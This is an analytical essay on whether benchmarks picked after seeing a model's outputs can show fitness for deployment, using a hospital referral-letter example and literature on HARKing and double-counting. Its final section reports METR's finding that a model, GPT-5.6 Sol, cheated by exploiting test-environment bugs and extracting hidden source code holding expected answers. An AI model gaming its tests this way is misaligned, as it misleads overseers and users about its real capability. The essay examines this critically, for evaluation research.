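# Benchmarks chosen after seeing what a model does: can they show that it is fit for deployment?

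## What a claim of fitness says, and what a benchmark score can add to it

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's performance. Researchers at first used benchmarks mainly to compare methods. A training procedure that raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to produce better models for other tasks as well. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), describes how people now also treat a model's score as a sign of how useful the model will be in the world, often without much evidence that the score predicts usefulness.

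General language models make this step harder because nobody trains them for a single job. A developer often learns what such a model does well by watching it work, and only then settles on an intended use, meaning the job, users and conditions for which a provider offers a system. The developer may also choose the test at that point. Either decision is a post hoc choice, meaning a decision about the use, the test or the scoring that someone makes after seeing results that bear on it. To judge whether a test chosen this way is good evidence, one first has to know what it is evidence for.

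### The parts of a fitness claim

A fitness claim is a claim that a given model, set up in a given way, does a stated job well enough for stated users and conditions. The table compares a full claim about a model that drafts letters referring patients from one doctor to another with a typical benchmark result, a score of 90% on GPQA. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time.

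| Part of the claim | Referral letters | 90% on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | a named version, one fixed prompt, access to the patient record | a named model, sometimes its settings |
| Task | drafting referral letters | multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| Users | doctors who read each draft before signing | unstated |
| Conditions | adult outpatient clinics, in their usual mix of cases | unstated |
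| Metric | share of drafts with no clinical error | share of questions answered correctly |
| Pass mark | 90% | unstated |
| Tolerated error | at most a 5% chance of passing a model that falls short | unstated |

In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) argues that a score belongs to a model under one protocol, whereas an obligation attaches to a deployment, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, memory, resource limits and whatever takes over when it fails. If the prompt changes, the old evidence no longer covers the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes in ten jurisdictions, takes a similar view in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide counts the prompt format and the way of querying the model as parts of the test, and asks evaluators who revise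 a prompt between runs to record each revision and its effect on the results.

A claim of fitness depends on the mix of conditions in which the model will be used. In deVadoss's notation, a task in context *c* fails with probability *p_c*, and that context makes up a share *q_c* of the work, so the deployment's failure rate is the sum of *q_c* × *p_c* over all contexts. Suppose a model fails on 2% of routine letters and 20% of letters for patients with several illnesses. Its overall failure rate is 3.8% if nine letters in ten are routine, but 11% if only half are. A provider can therefore lower its claimed failure rate by declaring an easier mix than the one its users bring. deVadoss's full definition also includes a time limit, a monitoring rule and a fallback for when the claim lapses. All the numerical evidence in the paper is synthetic, but the definition does not depend on it.

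Automated driving shows what goes wrong when a report leaves out the conditions. California had companies report how often their test vehicles disengaged from automated driving, along with the miles driven. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the companies chose different vehicles and routes, so a reported rate depends on the streets as well as the system. Lin, Guo and colleagues treat the users and the environment as part of the claim, whereas many reports add them later as a qualification.

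The choice of metric depends on what the system is used for. The Network's guide gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer wants it to miss no strong candidate, another wants it to let no weak one through, and a single accuracy figure serves neither well. Often no pass mark is stated. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking technical documentation against the EU's AI Act, lists as a typical gap documentation that calls a system "better than baseline" without giving an absolute level it has to reach.

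Readers can easily confuse the tolerated error with the pass mark. The pass mark is how often the model must succeed, while the tolerated error is how often the test may pass a model that deserves to fail. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, the tolerated error is 5%, and an auditor grades 100 fresh cases. By the exact binomial bound that deVadoss uses, the auditor can certify the claim only if at most four cases fail. A model that truly fails 10% of the time would show five or fewer failures in almost 6% of such audits, which is more than the tolerated 5%. So even 95 successes out of 100 are not enough to establish a success rate of 90%.

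### Construct validity

Even a complete claim needs a relevant test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a given algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality one can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures.

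Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is fair to infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two kinds of problem call for overlapping techniques. The same score is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test. On this view, validity is a property of a score taken together with a claim, and the further the claim goes beyond what the benchmark tested, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score on GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, but largely fails to support a claim of general reasoning.

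A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items matching a use described in plain words. They note that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. When they changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of matching items dropped sharply, so a good score for "programming" may be mostly a score for Python. Tests of the same subject can also rank models differently. Models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when the items asked them to complete a passage instead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared 56 benchmarks, similarly found that in some cases results agreed more closely between benchmarks that shared a format than between those that supposedly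 shared a concept.

Most benchmark builders have done little to rule this out. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or did not define it, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. Repeating a test does not solve this problem, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

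The difficulty is smaller for a narrow job. If the claim is about referral letters and the test consists of referral letters that doctors have graded, the test closely matches the claim. Two questions remain. The first is external validity, whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The second is whether accuracy on the test items matches accuracy on the whole population of such items. Evaluators often treat these two accuracies as the same, according to Future Ethics in its summary of a report by the US standards agency NIST. A hospital that has scores for a hundred letters graded last spring still needs to know how accurate the model will be on next year's letters.

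### Formative and summative tests

The same test can help to improve a system or to judge whether it is ready. Michael Scriven named these uses formative and summative evaluation in 1967. Johnson and Dick (2012), in *Evaluation in Instructional Design*, trace the distinction to a round of expensive new school curricula. Evaluators compared them with the old ones only after the textbooks were in print, and the comparison showed, later than it should have, that many students had learned very little. Scriven illustrated the distinction with an example from his colleague Bob Stake, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative evaluation and the guests tasting it is summative. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, stress that the soup is the same. They think it is a mistake to treat formative and summative tests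 as two kinds of instrument, because any test result can be interpreted either way.

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* applies this to AI benchmarks, which must point the right way when used as a compass and justify trust when used as a certificate. The best evidence that a benchmark can do the first without the second is a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. A researcher could still tell which of two methods is better, but a buyer with a pass mark of 85% would wrongly accept a model whose advertised 92% is really 81%. Koyejo adds that the order can also be unreliable, since developers can change it by training towards a particular test.

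Koyejo warns of migration, in which somebody produces a score for one purpose and somebody else uses it for another without the further evidence that the new use requires. A team that misreads a formative score wastes one of its own training cycles, but if the score is used for a summative verdict and the verdict is wrong, an unready system reaches people who had no part in the measurement.

Koyejo infers that formative work can rely on a rough signal, even a partly gamed one. Scriven disagreed, according to Clinton and Hattie. He held that careless measurement during development sends a project in the wrong direction, so formative work needs just as much rigour. His point is a good one for developers, but it does not affect fitness claims much. A fitness claim includes a pass mark, so the level of the score has to be right, and Koyejo's argument about that is sound.

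### Exploratory and confirmatory evidence

A second distinction is between exploratory work, which finds a claim in data, and confirmatory work, which tests the claim on data that played no part in finding it. A clerk who reads a model's drafts and remarks that the referral letters look unusually good has done exploratory work. This is useful because otherwise nobody might have thought to test referral letters. To confirm the remark, the hospital needs referral letters from the model that were not among those drafts.

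The distinction between exploratory and confirmatory testing does not correspond exactly to the one between formative and summative evaluation. A developer can run a confirmatory test in the middle of development, and a hospital board can give final approval based on exploratory data alone. The second case is the one that matters for post hoc benchmarks.

Writers on evaluation disagree about how strictly the claim must come before the data. Lin and colleagues call it a recurring mistake to begin with the data at hand. They argue that the evaluator should first define the capability or the decision, then work out what evidence it needs. The Network's guide also tells evaluators to state their purpose before they run anything. Salaudeen and colleagues are more permissive. They write that Olympiad scores may fail to show general reasoning but can still support a narrower claim, so discarding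 them would be wasteful. Their advice allows an evaluator to look at a result and then narrow the claim to fit it. This seems sensible, but it is also very close to what a provider does when it looks for the job its model did best and calls that the intended use.

### A hospital chooses a use

The example used throughout is a hospital group that tries a general language model on 20 kinds of paperwork, including discharge summaries, referral letters and insurance forms. Its staff grade 100 outputs of each kind as acceptable or not. Referral letters get the highest score. The group then declares referral letters to be the intended use and offers the 100 graded letters as the benchmark to show that the model is fit for it. The pass mark is 85%.

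The group doesn't know that the model's true success rate is 80% for every kind of paperwork. The claim that it reaches 85% on referral letters is false, and the same claim about any other kind of paperwork the group might have picked would also be false. For simplicity, assume that the graders make no mistakes and that each output succeeds or fails independently of the others.

This benchmark largely meets the standards of construct validity, because its items are real outputs of the job in question and competent people graded them. Any fault lies in the order of events. Imagine a second hospital that chose referral letters before seeing any output, then graded the same 100 letters and gave them the same grades. The timing of the choice doesn't change the quality of the letters, but it may change the strength of the evidence. The first hospital would have announced a different use if another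 kind of paperwork had scored highest, while the second had only one score to announce, good or bad. Critics go further and call the first hospital's test circular. The question is whether a benchmark chosen after seeing what a model does can show that the model is fit for a use chosen at the same time.

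## The circularity objection and the replies to it

People who call such a test circular pack several steps into one word. Written out, their argument runs like this:

1. The provider settled on its claim after seeing what the model does.
2. The provider took its standard of success from the model's own behaviour.
3. The outputs that suggested the claim are the same outputs that the provider offers as evidence for it.
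4. Developers build models to score well on a benchmark, and people gradually come to understand the capability as whatever that benchmark measures.
5. Because of premise 2, 3 or 4, an unfit model would probably have passed as well.
6. A result that an unfit model would probably have produced as well is little or no evidence of fitness.
7. So the score is little or no evidence that the model is fit.

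Every version of the objection needs premises 5 and 6, but critics can argue for premise 5 from premise 2, 3 or 4. In the definitional version, which uses premise 2, the model cannot fail because fitness is defined as whatever the model already does. In the double-counting version, which uses premise 3, the claim could be false, but the provider would have made a different claim if this one had looked bad. The feedback version, which uses premise 4, concerns a whole field over several years and can apply even to a test that a provider chose before seeing any outputs.

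Premise 1 describes how the definitional and double-counting versions of the objection usually arise, but it doesn't establish either of them. A critic who has shown only that the provider saw what the model does before choosing the benchmarks still has to show that an unfit model would have passed.

### Fitness defined as what the model does

Suppose the hospital's staff have no settled idea of what makes a good referral letter. They read the model's drafts, note their common features, such as a paragraph of history and a list of medicines, and declare any letter with those features acceptable. The model is then bound to pass, so the hospital's board could not learn from a score of 100% whether doctors can use the letters, even if the staff graded ten thousand more.

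Norbert Kerr made a similar complaint about research papers in psychology. In *HARKing* (1998), he named the practice of hypothesising after the results are known, which he defined as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. He argued that a hypothesis can succeed as a testable explanation only if it could fail, and that one fitted to known results has no immediate chance of failing. He suspected that HARKing does more harm than good, but conceded that the question was open.

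Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, replies that whether a claim can be false depends on its content, not on when somebody thought of it. The claim that all swans are white can be refuted even if its author came up with it after watching white swans. The hospital's claim can also be refuted, and it is in fact false, since the model succeeds on 80% of letters and the claim requires 85%. The hospital chose which job to claim based on the model's behaviour, but its staff graded the letters by their own clinical standard. The definitional version therefore does not apply to this hospital, although it would if the staff adjusted their standard to the drafts.

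### The same outputs used twice

The hospital's claim could be false, but the hospital had little chance of finding that out, because it would have made the claim about whichever kind of paperwork scored highest. This is the double-counting version of the objection, which philosophers of science have debated for decades under the name "prediction and accommodation". A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to.

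The philosopher of science John Worrall defended a strict rule that data used to construct a hypothesis should not count again as evidence for it. *Objectivity in Confirmation*, by Votsis, quotes his reason: one can build any core idea into a theory that has the right consequences, so a theory's fit with the data gives no empirical reason to prefer its core idea to another. *Novel Predictions*, by Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, summarises a later version of the view, in which Worrall distinguishes general theories, which leave some parameters free, from the specific theories that result when data fix those parameters. On this version, only data that played no part in fixing the parameters can confirm either kind of theory.

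The general claim that the model is good enough at some kind of paperwork has a free parameter, the kind of paperwork. The hospital used its grades to set that parameter to referral letters. On Worrall's account, those grades cannot also confirm that the model is good enough at referral letters, but the grades of another hundred letters can.

A brain-imaging study shows how badly double-counting can mislead. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They wanted to know whether activity in one part of the brain revealed the object's category and the task. They first used all the scans to pick out the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently under different conditions. They then divided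 the scans into two sets, used one to learn the typical pattern for each condition, and tried to identify the conditions in the other. They identified both the category and the task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But they got equivalent results when they ran the same analysis on random numbers.

When the researchers chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object's category dropped to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The category effect was therefore real and the task effect illusory, but the circular analysis had given both a score above 90%, so nobody could have told from the scores which was real.

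The researchers had kept the two sets of scans separate when they tested accuracy, but they had already used both sets to choose the voxels. The hospital would make the same mistake if it used all 100 grades to choose referral letters, then split the letters into two halves and presented the second half as confirmation of the first. Both halves would include some of the lucky grades that led the hospital to choose the letters.

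Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked the 134 brain-imaging papers of this type that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since some distortions may have been small and some claims may have rested on other results. They also considered selection harmless when the result would not depend on the selection criterion if there were no real effect. For example, if the hospital had chosen referral letters because it writes more of them than anything else, the choice would not have depended on luck in the grading.

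Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the danger to overfitting, in which a hypothesis captures the accidents of a sample along with any lasting pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting. Picking the highest of twenty scores has no such safeguard, but a large sample would provide one. If the hospital graded 10,000 outputs of each kind, the highest score would almost certainly be below 82%, so the hospital would not claim 85% for any kind. It could then choose a kind after seeing the scores and report its score from the same outputs with very little error.

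A larger sample would not answer the definitional version of the circularity objection, because that version does not depend on luck. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* similarly distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of existing knowledge.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects Worrall's rule in favour of a more general one. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), she proposes that data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit it and would very probably have fitted it less well had the claim been false. A test that meets this condition is a severe test. If the data also helped to choose the claim, one has to ask how probable it was that the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing, would produce so good a fit to a false claim.

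Mayo used to think that researchers should always state the hypothesis first, but a dent in her car changed her mind. She searched near the site of the accident for a vehicle whose tail fin matched the dent, and found one. The police had its driver return to the scene and back into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent both to find her suspect and as evidence against him, yet the evidence was excellent, because a car that had not hit hers would almost never match so well. She says the same of identifying a criminal from DNA and of using scales to find out how much weight one has gained. By contrast, somebody who searches through 20 unrelated factors for a correlation will find at least one "significant" result by chance more than half the time.

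The hospital's procedure looks much more like the search for correlations. If 85 acceptable letters out of 100 count as a pass, the false claim has about a 13% chance of passing at a hospital that named referral letters in advance. A hospital that picks the best of twenty kinds of paperwork has about a 94% chance of finding at least one false claim that passes. But if all 100 letters had been acceptable, the hospital could reasonably conclude that the model reaches 85% on referral letters, even though the same letters had suggested the claim. If the model's true success rate were just under 85% for every kind of paperwork, the chance of a perfect score on at least one of the twenty would be less than two in a million.

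Worrall's rule would not allow this conclusion. Mayo seems to be right here, because it would be absurd to learn nothing from a perfect score just because one looked at it first. But her criterion requires more information than his, since one has to know how many uses the provider considered and how it chose among them. A buyer who has only the published score for referral letters cannot work this out and would be safer following Worrall.

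Mayo also denies that new data are enough to make a test severe. A provider can announce its claim in advance and then test it on letters so simple that any model would pass. A severe test supports only the part of a claim that it examined. Mayo's example is the 1919 eclipse observations, which measured how the sun's gravity bends starlight. She argues that they supported, at most, that one piece of Einstein's general theory of relativity. Likewise, a good score on letters from adult clinics does not show how well a model handles letters about children.

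### Benchmarks that reshape the capability

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, describes the feedback version of the objection. To measure a capability such as reasoning, researchers must first decide what counts as evidence of it. They build those decisions into a benchmark and treat a high score as a sign of the capability in general. Developers then work to raise the score. In time, people begin to think of reasoning as what the benchmark measures, and they design later systems and benchmarks around that idea.

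Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from two familiar problems. Data contamination occurs when test items leak into a model's training data. Goodhart's law describes how a measure that stands in for what people want becomes a poor guide to it once they try to maximise the measure. In both cases, the capability itself stays the same, so a critic can still point to the gap between it and the score. Kalaitzidis worries that the idea of the capability shifts towards the benchmark until nobody notices a gap.

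Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit to detect the problem. The auditor states the claimed capability, identifies the theory behind it, works out which features a system would need to have that capability, and checks whether a system without those features could still pass. Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously from the world, without human-managed training pipelines. They suggest measuring how many attempts such a machine needs to learn a new task, compared with a human, and how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire language at a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure what a system achieves, not how it learns, so a system trained through a human-managed pipeline could pass them.

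Kalaitzidis's argument is conceptual, with one worked example. Kalaitzidis does not trace how the meaning of any capability changed over time, or show that the audit leads to better predictions, but does say that the argument would be refuted by evidence that ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as the audit's criteria do.

The audit also assumes that a claim is about the mechanism inside a system, but many claims of fitness are not. A doctor who signs a model's referral letters cares whether they are correct, not whether the model learned to write them through feedback from its environment.

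The hospital could still face a form of the problem. Suppose it grades letters with a checklist of correct names, doses and dates. Suppliers train their models to satisfy the checklist, and new staff use it to learn what a good letter is. After a few years every letter passes, but the specialists who receive the letters often can't tell what question they are supposed to answer. The hospital could grade new letters every month and not discover this. To find out, it would have to ask the specialists or count how often they write back for more information.

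### Does it matter when someone thought of the claim?

Some philosophers deny that it makes any difference whether a hypothesis predicted or accommodated the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, attributes this view to John Maynard Keynes and Colin Howson. Dellsén thinks it can make a difference, but gives two good reasons to reject a complete ban on accommodated data.

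There are two replies to the circularity objection. The first is that whether a fact was known before the theory is irrelevant by itself. Astronomers knew about a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but it still counts in the theory's favour because Einstein apparently did not use it to construct the theory. The second is that a complete ban on counting facts that a theory was designed to fit would punish people for improving their hypotheses. Suppose a well-supported theory cannot explain a new fact, and its author modifies it to fit the new fact as well as all the old ones. Under the ban, the better, modified theory would have no support because its author designed it to fit all the facts, while the original would keep all of its support.

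According to Dellsén, most philosophers now hold a weaker view, that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable way of constructing hypotheses. Peter Achinstein argues instead that the appeal of prediction comes from other factors, such as the procedure someone used to select the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*.

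Achinstein's explanation fits the hospital's case best. The order of events matters there only because it let the hospital select which scores to use. Anyone who says that evidence counts equally no matter when somebody thought of the claim should also count all the evidence, including the nineteen scores that the hospital leaves out of its benchmark. Together the twenty scores would show about 1,600 acceptable outputs out of 2,000. Unless there is reason to think letters are easier than the rest, this suggests a success rate near 80% and a lucky batch of letters. The first hospital therefore has more evidence than the second, which graded only letters, and the extra evidence counts against the first hospital's claim.

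Rubin defends HARKing on different grounds. He imagines a researcher who measures many effects of eating an apple a day and finds that it improves mood. The researcher then searches the literature and learns that vitamin C is supposed to improve mood and that apples contain plenty of it. Readers can judge from this literature how plausible the hypothesis was before the experiment, then raise their estimate in light of the result. Rubin thinks it does not matter that the researcher found the literature after seeing the result.

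The hospital could offer a similar rationale. Referral letters mostly rearrange facts already in the patient's record, so one might expect a language model to write them well. That may be a good reason to take the claim seriously, but it does not remove the luck from the 100 grades. Rubin treats the number of tests as a separate issue from the timing of the hypothesis. He thinks researchers need to correct for multiple tests when a positive result on any one test would have satisfied them. He thinks this is usually not the case, because their hypotheses rest on different theories. The hospital would have been satisfied with a good result on any of its twenty kinds of paperwork, so it needs to correct even on Rubin's account.

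Rubin also cites Jeffrey Vancouver, who likewise defends some hypothesising after the fact but warns that it may be inappropriate in studies of whether a measure predicts what it should, and possibly in studies of interventions. Using a benchmark to prove fitness for deployment is very close to the first kind of study.

Disclosing when a benchmark was chosen helps only somewhat. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about prediction, discusses a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction and so seems to claim more support than she has. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, make the same complaint about AI research and recommend preregistration. If the hospital tells its board that it chose the best of twenty, the board can discount the score, but it still won't know how the model does on letters in general.

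Dellsén identifies an advantage of accommodation that critics of post hoc choice tend to miss. A scientist who has already published a hypothesis has a motive to fake data that fit it, whereas one who designs a hypothesis around existing data had no such motive while collecting them. In the hospital's first round, nobody knew which kind of paperwork would become the product, so the staff had no reason to go easy on referral letters until the hospital announced its choice. Any later round of grading will be less vulnerable to luck but more so to wishful graders, so the hospital should hide from them which drafts its claim depends on, for example by mixing in letters that doctors wrote.

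### Choosing a job after watching the work

Employers often do what the hospital did. A manager notices that a new clerk writes excellent letters and gives her more letters to write. Few people would call this circular, and it would be strange to make the manager choose the clerk's duties before seeing any of her work.

The practice is sound because the manager mainly has to decide which job suits the clerk best. If the hospital has graded equally many outputs of every kind and has no other information, the highest-scoring kind is its best guess at what the model does best. In the example, the model is equally good at everything, so the guess does no harm. But a fitness claim also requires the model to be good enough, and the highest score is a poor guide to that because it is likely to include some luck.

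The manager also keeps reading the clerk's letters after giving her the job. A mistaken assignment shows up within weeks, and the manager can reverse it. So the evidence that eventually justifies the assignment includes a lot of work the clerk did after she was chosen. A provider that sells a model based on its trial outputs asks buyers to rely on the first impression alone.

Rubin discusses a similar case. In a post about his article *The Costs of HARKing*, which shares the article's title, he compares HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the bullet holes. On a web page with the same title, he discusses a shooter called Jane, whose results suggest that she is a good shot but cannot adjust for wind. Rubin accepts the shots as tentative support for this idea, but adds that one would want to test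 it again by having her shoot on windy days and calm ones.

### Criteria that depend on seeing outputs

Another reply is that evaluators have to see a model's outputs before they can write good criteria for them. Shankar and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence for this in *Who Validates the Validators?* They asked nine people with experience of building products on language models to write automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes and could grade the model's answers as good or bad while they worked.

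Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new types of bad answers, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the answers varied, both decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. Another participant could not decide whether to count a name that appeared only inside a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

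Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they discover students' mistakes. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. They recognise that this makes the result "a dependent, rather than independent assessment of quality". The study was small. Its task was a demonstration with no real users, so the study could not test whether the revised criteria met users' needs better than the original ones.

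The study makes it hard to insist that evaluators write their criteria without looking at any outputs. But the two forms of drift have different consequences for the circularity objection. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of error makes the test harder, so it cannot help an unfit model to pass. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model often falls short of "all" makes the test easier and moves the standard of success towards the model's behaviour, which is a small-scale instance of premise 2.

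Some relaxations are nevertheless justified. Hospital staff might at first reject every letter that leaves out the patient's occupation, then realise that specialists rarely need it. They can tell such a change from one made to suit the model by checking whether the reason for it would still hold if a different model, or a doctor, had written the letter. Specialists' rare need for the occupation passes this check, unlike the fact that the model hardly ever includes it.

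Staff can also develop their criteria on one batch of letters, stop changing the criteria, and use a different batch for the final score. One participant in the study thought everybody should have to look at at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. A hospital could easily set aside 20 letters for this.

### The hospital in three variants

After these replies, the hospital still has to work out which evidence it can use. That depends on how it chose referral letters and which letters it grades.

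The double-counting version of the objection succeeds in the original example, where the hospital reuses the 100 letters that led to its choice. The hospital was likely to find a kind of paperwork that seemed to reach 85% whether or not any really did, and a good rationale or full disclosure would not change that. Only a score too high for luck to explain, such as 100 out of 100, would support the claim.

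In the second variant, the hospital also chooses referral letters because they scored highest, but it then has the model draft 100 more and bases its claim on those alone. It keeps the same model, prompt, standard and pass mark. Luck in the first batch has no effect on the second, so the expected score is again 80% and the false claim will usually fail. The double-counting version of the objection no longer applies, even though the hospital saw the first scores before choosing this test and would not have chosen it otherwise.

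The new letters must be about new patients. If the model redrafts letters for the same 100 patients, and those patients happened to have simple histories, the new score will also be partly due to luck. The hospital must also accept the result. If it responds to a failure by testing the second-best kind of paperwork, and then the third-best, it is again choosing the benchmark based on the model's results.

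In the third variant, a clinical committee picks referral letters before the model has produced anything, because late letters are delaying treatment. The hospital has only one score and doesn't select among several, so it can use its first 100 letters as the test. It could even use letters colleagues had graded a month earlier, provided the committee knew nothing about the grades and would have chosen referral letters regardless of them. However, clinical need doesn't indicate what the model does well, so the committee may spend its effort on a task the model is very bad at. The second hospital needs an extra batch of letters but can choose a more promising use.

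For double-counting, then, looking first is harmless if the claim will still be tested against evidence that could contradict it. The objection succeeds if the hospital already had all the evidence when it chose. The definitional version concerns the standard instead, and can arise in any of the three variants. For example, the committee's staff might grade ten letters, notice that most of them omit the patient's allergies, and decide that allergies belong only in the record. If their only reason is that the model tends to omit them, every later batch will pass more easily, including the new letters in the second variant. The feedback version can also affect all three hospitals, if they grade with a checklist that suppliers have long trained their models to satisfy. The hospital whose committee chose the use in advance may find this hardest to notice, because it has done everything else properly.

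## Counting the choices made after results were seen, and what they do to a score

The hospital's trial involved many decisions besides the choice of referral letters, including which patients' records to use, how to word the prompt, who would grade the drafts and how many they would grade. Anyone who makes such a decision after seeing relevant results can raise the score, often without meaning to. An auditor can list the decisions and ask who made each one, when, and what they had seen by then.

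### An audit of the choices

The table applies these questions to the original hospital, on the assumption that it was careful about everything except the use.

| Choice | How results could influence it | Who made it, and when | What they had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | picking the job with the best score | project team, after the grading | all 20 scores |
| Population | leaving out clinics where the model did badly | clinical board, before the trial | nothing |
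| Tasks | replacing cases that the model failed | records office, before the trial | nothing |
| Metric | changing "acceptable" to "acceptable after small corrections" | clinical board, before the trial | nothing |
| Pass mark | settling on 85% after a score of 87% | clinical board, before the trial | nothing |
| Prompt and tools | trying a dozen prompts and keeping the best | project team, before the trial | a few practice drafts |
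| Grader | replacing a strict grader with a lenient one | clinical board, before the trial | nothing |
| Exclusions | discarding a bad draft as a technical fault | clinical board, which allowed none | nothing |
| When to stop | grading until the score is high enough | clinical board, before the trial | nothing |

The last column matters more than the date, because a committee that meets before the grading may already have watched the supplier's demonstration. The practice drafts do no harm as long as the hospital does not later count them.

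Even choices that seem administrative, such as when to stop grading, can raise a model's chance of passing. Suppose a team grades up to 100 referral letters one at a time, and stops once it has graded at least 20 and the running score is at least 85%. A model with a true success rate of 80% has a 41% chance of passing at the twentieth letter, and more chances after that. If the team had to grade all 100 letters, the chance would be 13%.

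Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, catalogues the choices researchers can make after seeing results in studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. To show their effect, she simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull one's estimate towards it. She varied the model, the system prompt, the content of the questions, the treatment of outliers and two other features of the design, which gave 2,430 versions of the study. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

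Vaccaro thinks standard benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because their items and metrics are fixed. That protection is much weaker when a provider chooses or assembles its benchmark after watching the model. Trying another version also often takes only seconds and costs a few cents, and the attempt need not appear in the published report.

The prompt alone can greatly change a result. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Mistral labelled 37.1% of texts about abortion as opposed to it when the prompt stressed safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Both prompts were reasonable, and both results were well below the 67.5% in the reference labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that even paraphrasing a prompt or slightly changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can lead researchers to find an effect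 that doesn't exist.

The test date is also a choice. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred short everyday tasks on leading models each day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Accuracy varied enough from day to day that the top three models often swapped places. Because the full set costs less than $50 to run, a provider can run it daily and publish only its best day's score. An auditor should therefore ask how many times the provider ran the test.

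### One set of runs, three time horizons

A decision about what to exclude can affect a score more than all the other choices. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

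METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

A developer free to pick a rule after seeing these figures could have advertised a time horizon more than twenty times as long as METR's standard one. METR had its rule before the test, but published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. After the model had made its attempts, METR still had to decide which were cheating. It also noted that the wording of the prompts and tasks might affect how often a model cheats.

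Discarding the disputed attempts was not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. When a score is used to claim fitness for deployment, the intended use should decide how disputed attempts are scored. Someone who wants working software has no use for a program that passes only because the model found the hidden tests, so cheating should count as failure.

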